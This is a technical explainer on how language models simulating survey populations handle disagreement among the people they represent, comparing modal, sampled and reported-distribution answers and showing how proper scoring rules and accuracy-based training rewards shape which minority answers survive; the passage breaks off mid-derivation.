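# Should a Model Representing a Population Give Its Most Common View or Sample Its Spread?

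## Three ways to answer for a population

Researchers and companies ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer for groups of people. A model might predict how the public would respond to a survey before anyone pays to run it, or play the residents of a simulated society. People in a group rarely all agree, so the model needs some way to handle their disagreement.

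Suppose 100 people answer a question with three options, and 60 choose A, 30 choose B and 10 choose C. The group's opinion distribution is the share of people who give each answer, here 60%, 30% and 10%. A language model can stand in for the 100 people in three ways.

If 60% of a population would choose A, 30% B and 10% C, a model representing that population can answer in three ways. It can give the modal answer, which is the most common one, and so answer A every time. It can give a sampled answer, drawn at random so that each option's chance equals its share. A thousand requests would then return roughly 600 As, 300 Bs and 100 Cs. Or it can give a reported distribution, writing "60% A, 30% B, 10% C" every time.

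Modal answers leave out the ten people who chose C, along with the 30 who chose B. This is an example of minority erasure, in which a model gives minority answers less often than people hold them, or never gives them. Sampling produces C in one reply out of ten on average, but a user who collects only ten replies has about a 35% chance of never seeing it. A user who collects a single reply and gets A can't tell whether it was sampled or modal. Reporting the distribution includes C in every reply, along with the share of people who chose it.

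Each of the three ways can be correct, depending on the task. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads more than half the time. A model that continues a sentence about a coin toss should write "heads" as often as people write it in such sentences. Asked to predict the next toss, it should pick heads every time, because no other policy is right more often. Asked for the odds, it should state them. Problems arise when someone wants one of these outputs but uses another in its place.

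### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model is told to answer with a single letter, the answer takes only one step, and the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" at that step are the model's token probabilities for the question.

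The picking can happen in more than one way. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts them first: it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the likeliest tokens, and a temperature above 1 evens things out. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, which is greedy decoding. Suppose a model's token probabilities happened to match the 100 people exactly. Its answers would then come out as follows (rounded):

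| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

The same model can give the modal answer or a properly sampled one, depending on its temperature. Temperature never changes which option is most likely, and only a temperature of 1 preserves the model's original probabilities.

When a model writes "60% A", it generates the "60" as text, token by token. That number need not match the probability the model would have put on the letter A if it had been instructed to answer with a letter. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two using the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. Under one prompt, the model had to simulate an answer from a typical respondent in a given country and reply with one character. Under the other, it had to give percentages.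 Averaged over three openly available models, the top option differed between the two prompts on 37% of questions.

The methods also differ in how widely they spread the answers. Liu and colleagues measured spread on a scale from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (a perfectly even split), where the 60/30/10 group scores 0.82. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the human answers averaged 0.75, the token probabilities 0.32 and the written percentages 0.85. The token probabilities therefore made people seem to agree far more than they do, while the written percentages made them seem slightly more divided. The written percentages are often more accurate than the token probabilities, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that they are also more accurate than repeated sampling for most general-purpose models.

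Sampled answers can also differ from token probabilities because of temperature or reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the final letter then depends on its conclusion. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested the same model with and without reasoning. The instructions told it to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one in four, and the other letter the rest of the time. When Qwen3.8 27B answered immediately, its choices missed the stated probabilities by 9.1 percentage points on average. When it reasoned first, the average error rose to 18.4 points, and it chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies where the stated probabilities were unequal.

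Three commercial models did much the same in Foster's test. In 960 attempts each, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never chose the less likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna chose it 6 times. Faithful sampling would have chosen it about 166 times. When Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number, the counts rose to between 168 and 179. The models could evidently turn a random number into the right choice, but without the tool they didn't have one.

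Some survey prompts that ask a model to simulate "a typical respondent" can fairly be read as asking for the modal answer, and a model that always picks A has followed them. That reading doesn't explain Foster's result, because those instructions spelled out the probabilities. Nor does it explain the results for the older GPT-4o in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026). When told to draw from a 50/30/20 distribution, the model gave answers that split roughly 98/2/1 over 200 separate requests. With a 70/30 target, it gave the first option every time, yet it correctly wrote "70/30" when asked to describe the distribution.

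A higher temperature would not have fixed it. On some of these tasks, Jang and colleagues found a gap of more than 14 between the scores of the top two options. The scores are logarithmic, so a gap of 14 makes the first option about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. Turning that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Models do better when they produce many draws in one reply. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, described a biased coin to several models and asked for a string of 30 flips. The share of heads tracked the stated odds much more closely than the token probabilities did. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that generated samples in some cases fit the target better than a true random sampler's would. Such a close fit may mean the draws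 aren't independent. When Foster let models see their own earlier choices at even odds, Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each letter in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. A fair coin would be expected to do so in about 12. The model got the overall shares right by balancing its totals, so each choice depended on the ones before it.

### Uncertainty about a fact and division among people

A forecaster who says "There is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow" is describing how sure they are about one event, whereas "80% of people favour this law" describes how people divide and can be true even if nobody is unsure of anything.

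The US National Weather Service defines its rain percentage as the likelihood of measurable precipitation at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. A single dry day can't refute an 80% forecast, so checking it takes many days. A meteorologist in NPR's *Confusion with a Chance of Clarity* (2014) explained that a 20% chance means rain in two of every ten similar weather situations, so an 80% chance should mean rain in eight. One can check the claim about the law by asking a good sample of people a single question, and no later event will show that the 20% who oppose the law were wrong.

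Disagreement among people can also combine with a model's uncertainty about how they are split. A model might estimate that 80% of people favour the law but be quite unsure of that figure, so that anything from 65% to 90% is plausible.

Using the wrong check can penalize a model for describing a population accurately. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) examines the common practice of treating the majority's answer as correct and testing whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model correctly puts 60% on A for the group of 100 and is just as accurate about the shares on every other question. Its top choice always matches the majority's, so the test counts it as right 100% of the time and marks it down 40 points here for being only 60% confident. Baan and colleagues confirmed the effect on a set of language puzzles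 with 100 human answers each. A hypothetical model that reproduced the human shares perfectly had a calibration error of 0.25, which it could have reduced only by misstating those shares. An ordinary trained model had a lower error, 0.14, even though it picked the majority answer only 74% of the time.

The opposite mistake is to treat votes as evidence of truth. If 100 people split 60/30/10 over the capital of Australia, the 60 may well have chosen Sydney, although the capital is Canberra. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that vote shares can be used as probabilities only if, among questions where the leading option has 60% of the votes, that option is correct 60% of the time. This condition may not apply to questions such as whether a law is good, because they may have no correct answer.

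A model's confidence also doesn't reliably show where people disagree. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) audited a general-purpose commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. The model judged whether each of 142,658 online comments was toxic, and Yadav compared its answers with the fraction of human raters who had called the comment toxic. Yadav points out that a 50% split among raters is a contested value judgement, not a 50% chance of error. The model's confidence had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how much the raters disagreed, and where it put toxicity at 97%, the raters averaged 49%. Yadav made the test harder by deliberately including extra contested comments. A specialist toxicity model called Perspective did track human disagreement, so not all models fail in this way.

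### The stages of training

The stages of training a language model pull its answers in different directions. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The training penalty, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that this pushes a model towards giving each answer as often as the writers of its training text did. Those writers are not a random sample of any country, so the proportions may be wrong for the group a user has in mind.

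Everything after pretraining is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict good responses to example requests. The penalty is still cross-entropy, but the examples come from a collection that somebody assembled for helpfulness, and their frequencies reflect that collection.

Preference training usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Wagner and Abend stress that rewards in general apply to one response at a time, never to a distribution of responses. If A scores slightly higher than B, the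 model gets the highest total reward by always answering A. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model, which keeps some probability on B and C.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The reward is 1 if a mathematics answer equals the known solution or a computer program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers can apply this method to surveys by giving a reward of 1 when the model's answer matches the one a real person gave, but this reward favours the majority answer.

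### Three meanings of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues also supplied the vocabulary in which researchers discuss what a model should do about disagreement. They call a system pluralistic if it can represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives, and they define three versions:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.
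- A steerable pluralistic model faithfully takes on a perspective that the user requests, such as a school of philosophy or the outlook of a particular group.
- A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give any answer as a chosen reference population is.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, still sorts the field by these three definitions.

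Sampling answers fits the definition of distributional pluralism almost word for word, though the fit is visible only across many replies. No single reply meets the Overton standard, since each contains only one answer choice. The modal answer fails both definitions whenever people disagree. It can still be good steering if the user asked for the majority's view. If the user asked the model to answer as the group, this is less clear because, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, the perspective of a whole population may contain disagreement.

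The reported distribution is harder to classify. It gives all three answers, as an Overton answer does, and adds how many people hold each. An Overton answer alone would read the same if the 100 people had split 34/33/33, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each view to remedy false balance. An Overton answer might also leave out C, depending on whether 10% counts as a significant swath. But on a strict reading, a model that writes the same three percentages every time isn't distributionally pluralistic, because it never gives the answer B. Meister and colleagues take a looser view and count token probabilities, strings of samples and written percentages as three ways to express one distribution. The looser view is more useful for measurement, provided that nobody treats a good score on one of the three as evidence about the other two.

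All of this assumes a named population. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, one of which prefers option A by 80 to 20 while the other rejects it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the combined 50/50 split exactly, but it is off by 60 percentage points on each group.

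## What scoring rules reward

Once a user has named a population, they can test a model against its members' answers, but the result depends heavily on the scoring formula. For the group of 100 people who split 60/30/10, one natural formula ranks "always answer A" above a perfect description of the group, while another ranks it below blind guessing.

### Grading a distribution against one answer

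A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated distribution against an observed answer. Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that the usual ways of grading forecasts could lead forecasters to predict something other than what they thought would happen, because it earned better marks. Brier proposed that forecasters give a probability for every possible outcome. The grader then compares each probability with what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the rest), squares the differences and adds them up.

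The same formula works for survey answers. Let q(k) be the probability that the model puts on answer k, let y be the answer that one respondent gives, and let square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. Then

Brier loss = Σ (q(k) − [k = y])²

where the sum runs over all the answers. Lower is better, and the loss runs from 0 to 2. A model that states 60/30/10 loses 0.26 when the respondent chose A, 0.86 when they chose B and 1.26 when they chose C.

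The other classic rule, the logarithmic score, looks only at the probability of the answer that the respondent gave:

log loss = −ln q(y)

Log loss is the cross-entropy penalty used in pretraining. A model that predicts 60% A, 30% B and 10% C gets a loss of 0.51 nats for a respondent who chose A, 1.20 for B and 2.30 for C. Flipping the sign of a loss turns it into a reward, and adding a constant doesn't change which distribution does best.

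Let p(k) be the share of the population that gives answer k, and let the expected loss be the average loss over respondents drawn at random. A scoring rule is proper if no distribution has a lower expected loss than p, and strictly proper if every other distribution has a higher one. Gneiting and Raftery give the standard modern treatment in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), and trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

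Proving that the Brier loss is strictly proper takes two steps. Expanding the square gives a loss of 1 − 2q(y) + Σ q(k)² for a respondent who answers y. Averaging over respondents and rearranging gives

expected Brier loss = Σ (q(k) − p(k))² + 1 − Σ p(k)²

The term 1 − Σ p(k)² depends only on how divided the population is, so the model can affect only the sum of squared differences, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.

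Under the log loss, a model that states q instead of p expects to lose an extra Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)), summed over the answers that somebody gives. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. So the negative of this sum, Σ p(k) ln(q(k)/p(k)), is at most Σ q(k) − Σ p(k), which can't be above zero because the p(k) add up to 1 and the q(k) to no more than 1. Stating q therefore never gives a lower expected loss than stating p, and it gives the same expected loss only if the two are identical.

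These two rules belong to a large family. McCarthy characterised the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts, and Savage developed the theory in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of Savage's result, which can be pictured as a bowl-shaped curve over all the possible distributions. When a model states q, it is scored by the straight line (or flat plane) that touches the bowl at q, and its expected score is the height of that line at the true distribution p. The bowl never dips below any of these lines, so no line is higher at p than the one that touches the bowl there, and the model gets that line by stating p. Every proper rule, apart from some degenerate cases, comes from a bowl like this, and the rule is strictly proper if the bowl has no flat stretches.

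### The group of 100

Exact match, a simpler rule than either, scores 1 if the model's answer matches the respondent's and 0 otherwise. If the model gives each answer k with probability q(k), it matches a random respondent with probability Σ q(k)p(k). Always answering A matches 60% of the time. Sampling answers in proportion to their shares of the population matches 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, and guessing uniformly matches 33% of the time.

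| Model's probabilities for A/B/C | Expected exact match (higher is better) | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 (the truth) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | infinite |
| 98/1/1 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.85 |
| 33/33/33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

Certainty in A ranks first on exact match and last on the other two measures, below even uniform guessing, which uses no information about the group. Its rank against uniform guessing depends on how the group is split. With three options, certainty in the top answer has a lower expected Brier loss than uniform guessing once more than two-thirds of people hold that answer. Its expected loss is still higher than that of the group's true distribution, unless everyone agrees and the two are identical.

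The expected Brier and log losses are both lowest for the true distribution, but they can penalize other distributions very differently. Suppose a model gets the ratio of A to B right but leaves out C, stating 67/33/0. Its expected Brier loss is 0.56, barely worse than the 0.54 it would get for the true distribution. Its expected log loss is infinite. If it gives C a 1% chance (66/33/1), its expected log loss falls to 1.04, still noticeably above the 0.90 it would get for the true distribution. Anyone worried about minority erasure has a reason to prefer the log loss, because the Brier loss penalizes dropping a small group so lightly. *this-that-model-1.0* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) presents the same property as an advantage, since the Brier loss limits the penalty for rare confident errors. With the log loss, a single respondent who picks an answer the model had ruled out makes the average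 infinite, however well the model did on everyone else.

### Why exact match favours certainty

If a model that samples at 60/30/10 moves one percentage point of probability from B to A, it matches the A respondents slightly more often and the B respondents slightly less often, and its expected exact match rises by 0.3 of a percentage point. Each further point moved from B to A adds the same amount, so the best policy is to move all of B's probability to A, and then all of C's.

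The sum Σ q(k)p(k) is linear in the model's probabilities. The possible distributions over three answers form a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C", and a linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) points out that if two answers tie for most common, any mixture of them does equally well. Otherwise, the only optimum is certainty in the most common answer. The Brier loss doesn't have this problem because its expected value grows as the model moves further from the true distribution. Moving a share s from B to A, starting at the true distribution, raises the expected loss by 2s², so moving twice as far raises it four times as much.

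Gneiting and Raftery call this payment, q(y), the "linear score", and say that it isn't proper "despite its intuitive appeal". Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, warn against using it to measure language models for the same reason. Grading a reported distribution q by its total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) from one respondent's answer is equivalent to using the linear score. A respondent who chose A counts as 100/0/0, so the distance from q is 1 − q(A). On average, the true report of 60/30/10 would be 0.54 away from a respondent, while "100% A" would be only 0.40 away. Total variation distance is safe for comparing a model with the known shares of a whole population, because then it is zero only when the two match.

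A benchmark that reports accuracy at temperature 0 has a milder problem. It checks only whether the model's most likely answer matches. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score and classify it as proper but not strictly proper, which means that no distribution scores better than the true one, but a badly wrong one can score equally well if it has the same top answer. Distributions of 60/30/10, 100/0/0 and 40/35/25 all score 0.60 on the group of 100 because A is the top answer in each.

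Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, pins down what separates exact match from a proper score. Write the Brier reward as 2q(y) − Σ q(k)², which is 1 minus the Brier loss. Then

exact match = ½ × Brier reward + ½ × Σ q(k)²

The last sum is the chance that two independent answers from the model are the same. It doesn't depend on what respondents said, and it is largest when the model always gives the same answer. A model that switches from faithful sampling to "always A" loses 0.13 on the Brier part of the formula and gains 0.27 on the repetition part. Its exact-match score therefore rises by 0.14, entirely because it repeats its answer more often.

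Fan writes about mathematics problems, which have one right answer each. The conflict arises there when a model can't tell similar problems apart, so the usual method is right for 70% of them and wrong for the rest. The same conflict arises with people whom a prompt doesn't distinguish. Fan also shows that subtracting half of Σ q(k)² from exact match is the only correction of its kind that works. For the group of 100, subtracting a quarter of the sum would make 80/20/0 the best distribution, and subtracting all of it would make 47/32/22 the best.

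Adding detail about the respondents changes which answers the best policy gives under exact match. Suppose 50 of the 100 people live in a city and split 45/3/2 among A, B and C, while the other 50 live in the country and split 15/27/8. If the prompt says where each person lives, the best policy is to answer A for every city dweller and B for everyone else. The match rate rises to 72%, but the combined output is 50% A and 50% B, which overstates B by 20 points and still never includes C.

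### Paying each answer its share

Rewarding each answer by the share of people who hold it (0.60 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C) gives the same expected reward as exact match, Σ q(k)p(k), because it averages the exact-match reward over all respondents instead of drawing one. Minority answers then always receive some reward, and the reward is less noisy, but always answering A still scores 0.60 on average and faithful sampling 0.46.

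That reward doesn't account for how often the model already gives each answer. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) collect a group of answers from the model and reward each one by its target share minus its frequency among the other answers in the group. (They also double the result, which doesn't affect the argument.) A model that samples at 98/1/1 would on average receive −0.38 for an A, +0.29 for a B and +0.09 for a C, so training pushes it away from A. Once its answers match the population, the average reward for every answer is zero and the push stops. Arabi and colleagues prove that, in expectation, updates based on these rewards reduce the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target.

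### Learning the shares from single answers

Arabi and colleagues' method requires knowing the target shares. A strictly proper score doesn't, because it can use one respondent's answer at a time. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster who must give the same forecast every time scores best by stating a 30% chance of rain. The average loss is then 0.42, compared with 0.44 for a 20% forecast. Each forecast is scored only against rain or no rain, but the average loss is lowest at the observed frequency. Brier remarked that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it.

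The same thing happens inside a language model trained on log loss. Each respondent's answer raises the model's underlying score for that answer and lowers its scores for the others. If the model is already at 60/30/10, each A answer raises A's score by 0.4 units, and each B or C answer lowers it by 0.6. Sixty increases of 0.4 cancel forty decreases of 0.6, and the changes to B's and C's scores cancel as well. At 98/1/1, the 60 A answers raise A's score by only 0.02 each, while the other 40 lower it by 0.98 each, so the model moves back towards the true shares.

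According to Gneiting and Raftery, if we choose the model with the best average score over a sample, the chosen model approaches the truth as the sample grows, provided that the score is strictly proper and the truth is among the available models. With only 100 randomly chosen people, an observed share of 60% still has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the respondents aren't representative of the population, the model will learn the shares among the people who answered.

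If an exact-match reward used the same 100 answers, its optimum would still be 100/0/0. The choice of reward can therefore remove a minority view from the model's output even when the data fully represent it.

### Grading sampled answers

The Brier and log losses require the model's probabilities, which a grader may not have. Some models return only text. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of each final answer depends on all the chains of thought it might have written. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical when there are very many. Often a grader can only sample the model's answers.

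A grader that scores one answer from the model against one respondent's answer can't make sampling better than always giving the best single answer, however it assigns scores. Suppose the score depends only on the model's answer a and the respondent's answer y. Each possible a then has a fixed average score over respondents. A model that samples gets an expected score equal to the average of these values, weighted by its probabilities, and that can't exceed the highest of them.

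Weather forecasters met the same problem with ensembles, sets of simulated outcomes that they treat as random draws. In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro considers an event with a one-in-four chance of happening. A forecaster who draws a single yes or no at the correct odds has an expected squared error of 3/8, compared with 1/4 for one who always says no. Ferro shows that the only scores that are fair to a single random draw are trivial ones, which don't distinguish between reasonable distributions.

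Two answers are enough. Ask the model the question twice, independently, call the answers a and a′, and pay

[a = y] + [a′ = y] − [a = a′]

The possible payments are:

| The model's two answers | Payment |
|---|---|
| Both match the respondent | 1 |
| Only one matches | 1 |
| Neither matches, and they differ | 0 |
| Neither matches, and they are the same | −1 |

Repeating a right answer earns nothing extra, and repeating a wrong one loses a point. On average, each of the two matching terms is worth Σ q(k)p(k) and the subtracted term is worth Σ q(k)², so the expected score is 2Σ q(k)p(k) − Σ q(k)², which is the expected Brier reward. For the group of 100, faithful sampling earns 0.46, uniform guessing 0.33 and "always A" 0.20. Shao and colleagues use this estimate to evaluate language models. They built a broader measure from it, and across different models and stages of training its correlation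 with cross-entropy loss was −0.966 (negative because one is a reward and the other a loss). The two kinds of proper score therefore ranked the models in nearly the same order.

The two answers must be independent. A model that could see its first answer might always give A and then B. The answers would always differ, and 90% of respondents would match one of them, so the pair would earn 0.90, nearly twice as much as faithful sampling. Models do adjust their choices when they can see earlier ones, as Foster found with Gemma 4, so a grader should request the two answers separately instead of asking for both in one reply.

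More draws make the estimate less noisy. Cheng and colleagues take 32 draws per question, then average the matches with the respondent's answer over all the draws and the agreements between draws over every pair. As Fan notes, no fixed number of draws can give an unbiased estimate of the log loss. The expected value of any score based on a fixed number of draws is a polynomial in the model's probabilities, and a logarithm isn't a polynomial. For example, if C never appears in 32 draws, the model's true chance of saying C might be 1% or zero. If the respondent answered C, the log loss is finite in the first case and infinite in the second.

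Ferro shows that applying the Brier formula to percentages calculated from a model's sampled answers also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a true chance of 25%, a model scored on two answers does best by never predicting it. With four answers, it does best by predicting the event 17% of the time, and with eight, 21%. Random variation among the answers counts as error, so a model can improve its score by varying less. Ferro's corrected formula subtracts the part of the loss that comes from this variation.

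Total variation distance has a similar bias even if the grader knows the population's shares. Arabi and colleagues show that when a grader scores a group of draws by its distance from the target, the best-scoring model may never give the rarer answers. With pairs of draws, a model that matches the 60/30/10 distribution exactly has an average distance of 0.37 from it, while a model that answers A 71% of the time, B 29% of the time and C never averages 0.34.

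If the grader can read the model's probability for the answer it drew, one draw is enough for training. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward of [a = y] − q(a) and explains that updates based on it follow half the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) of the Brier reward. As *SanSi* (2026) explains, a wrong answer is penalised more if the model gave it more probability, and a right one is rewarded more if the model gave it less. This doesn't contradict Ferro, because the reward now depends on the model's probability as well as its answer. However, the training software must treat q(a) as a fixed number when it calculates each update. A model that maximised its average reward would choose 47/32/22, because that average subtracts the whole of Σ q(k)² instead of half.

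### Answers on a scale

Many survey questions have ordered answers, so a near miss may deserve some credit. Suppose 100 people rate a proposed law from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and the ratings from 1 to 5 receive 35, 20, 5, 10 and 30 responses. A model that must give one rating for the group has at least three defensible choices, depending on how its user scores errors.

Under exact match, the best answer is the mode, which is 1. Under absolute error (the distance between the model's rating and the respondent's), the best answer is the median, which is 2. Raising the model's rating slightly moves it closer to everyone who gave a higher rating and further from everyone else, so raising it helps only while more than half the people gave a higher rating. Under squared error, the best answer is the mean, which is 2.8. If the model has to choose a whole number, it should choose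 3, a rating that only five of the 100 people gave.

So a user who asks for "the typical answer" might reasonably get strong opposition, mild opposition or neutrality. None of these shows that the group is polarised. Sampling doesn't lower the expected loss here either, because each loss is computed from a single answer and the linearity argument still applies.

The ranked probability score grades the whole distribution and takes the order into account. It turns the scale into a series of yes-or-no questions: is the rating 1, is it 2 or lower, is it 3 or lower, is it 4 or lower? Let Q(k) be the total probability that the model puts on ratings up to k. Then

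ranked probability score = Σ (Q(k) − [y ≤ k])²

where k runs from 1 to 4, and lower is better. Each term is a squared error on a yes-or-no question, so its expected value is lowest when Q(k) equals the true share of people at or below k. Getting every one of those shares right means getting the whole distribution right, which makes the score strictly proper.

Suppose a respondent chose 5, and two models had each given that rating a 60% chance. One put its remaining 40% on 4 and the other put it on 1. Both have a Brier loss of 0.32 and the same log loss, but the ranked probability score is 0.16 for the first model and 0.64 for the second.

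A model that puts all its probability on one rating has a ranked probability score equal to its absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery point out this property for the continuous version of the score, and the property lets a user compare single answers and distributions in the same units. For the polarised group, the best single rating is the median, 2, which has an expected error of 1.5. The true distribution scores about 0.93. Putting an equal 20% on every rating requires no information about the group and still scores 0.98, much better than the median.

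Gneiting and Raftery also give a form that works with two independent draws. On a scale with steps of one unit, the loss is

½ (|a − y| + |a′ − y| − |a − a′|)

This is the two-answer reward with distances in place of matches. The first two terms penalize the model for answers far from the respondent's, and the last term rewards it for answers that are far from each other.

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* disputes the usual case for the ranked probability score in football, which is that a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win, and argues that counting distance between outcomes adds nothing to the usual aims of scoring rules. All strictly proper scores are optimized by a model that matches the population exactly, so the choice of score matters only when comparing imperfect models. A model that mistakes strong support for strong opposition will distort an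 average rating, or a count of supporters and opponents, more than one that mistakes it for mild support. For a choice between political parties, there may be no agreed order to use. The training reward for Laya, a model that *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) examines, reflects this distinction by including the ranked probability score only for questions answered on a scale.

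## Why accuracy rewards favour the majority answer

A model that maximised exact match on the group of 100 would always answer A, because exact match isn't a proper score. But each training update only slightly shifts the probabilities the model learned in earlier training. The final probabilities depend on the rewards, the starting probabilities, the length of training and any penalty for moving away from the start.

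### How rewards move probability

Suppose a model starts out matching the group exactly, at 60/30/10, and earns a reward whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. It answers A and gets a match on 36% of attempts (60% of 60%), B on 9% and C on 1%. One simple way to train on these rewards is to throw away the misses and retrain the model on the matches, 78% of which are As. Repeating this gives:

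| Round | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 |
| 1 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 4 |
| 2 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% | 8 |
| 3 | 94% | 6% | 0.07% | 16 |

C is at a disadvantage to A in every round because the model gives it less often and it matches fewer people when given. A matches twice as many people as B, so the ratio of A to B doubles each round and its natural logarithm rises by about 0.69.

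Reinforcement learning usually makes smaller adjustments. It bases them on each answer's advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the model's current average reward. At 60/30/10 the average reward is 0.46, so the advantages are +0.14 for A, −0.16 for B and −0.36 for C.

A common idealisation of this process is the replicator equation, which comes from population biology. As *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) explains, the logarithm of each option's probability changes at a rate equal to its advantage. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the equation as the limit of certain learning rules as their steps become very small, and sums it up as "Grow what is above average". Let r(k) be the expected reward for answer k, which under exact match is the share of people who hold it. Subtracting B's rate from A's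 cancels the average reward and leaves

rate of change of ln(q(A)/q(B)) = r(A) − r(B)

The log-ratio of A to B therefore climbs at a constant 0.3 per unit of training time, and the ratio itself grows exponentially. A smaller gap between the answers slows this down, but with enough training the minority answer's probability still approaches zero. If 51% of people hold one view and 49% the other, the gap in reward is 0.02 instead of the 0.2 for a 60/40 split, so the log-ratio takes ten times as long to rise by the same amount.

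Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a structural result of maximising expected reward and doesn't come from poor exploration. Their abstract describes the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward. Their theorem, which applies ordinary gradient ascent to a model's softmax scores, is less tidy. With a(k) for the advantage of answer k, it gives

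rate of change of ln(q(A)/q(B)) = q(A)a(A) − q(B)a(B)

Each advantage is now multiplied by the answer's own probability, because the model learns about an answer only when it produces that answer. The model still heads for the majority answer, but the minority answers disappear slowly. At 60/30/10, the log-ratio of A to B rises at 0.13 per unit of time, and this rate falls towards zero as A takes over. With two possible answers, the ratio eventually grows in proportion to training time rather than exponentially. From a 60/40 start, getting from 99:1 to 999:1 takes about eight and a half times as long as reaching 99:1.

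The same multiplication creates a feedback loop in which answers the model already gives often receive larger updates. A model that starts at 5/35/60 on our group will at first raise B's score faster than A's, even though A matches twice as many people. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from an AI safety research group, explores such cases with three possible actions. In its smooth version of training, the action with the highest reward always dominates eventually, but a different one can be the most likely if the run stops early. Chance also matters when each update relies on a small batch of answers. In simulations where two equally good actions started with equal probability, runs ended with very different mixtures of the two, depending on which the model happened to try first.

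Sinha and colleagues say that collapse happens even between answers with equal rewards. Suppose a population splits 45/45/10 between answers A, B and C. A and B have the same advantage, so whichever the model gives more often pulls further ahead. This happens only while the model still sometimes gives C, because if all its answers earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the average update would change nothing.

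A real language model uses the same parameters for every question, so its probabilities can't change as freely as these equations assume. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a version for language models trained with RLVR, which resembles the replicator equation with added noise and a term for how training on one prompt affects the answers to another.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

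Let s(k) be the starting model's probability for answer k. The usual penalty for drifting away from that model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(k) ln(q(k)/s(k)), which is zero when the model hasn't moved and positive otherwise. A number called β sets its weight, and training then maximises

Σ q(k)r(k) − β Σ q(k) ln(q(k)/s(k))

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short derivation of the optimum. Define a new distribution

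g(k) = s(k) exp(r(k)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(k) and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

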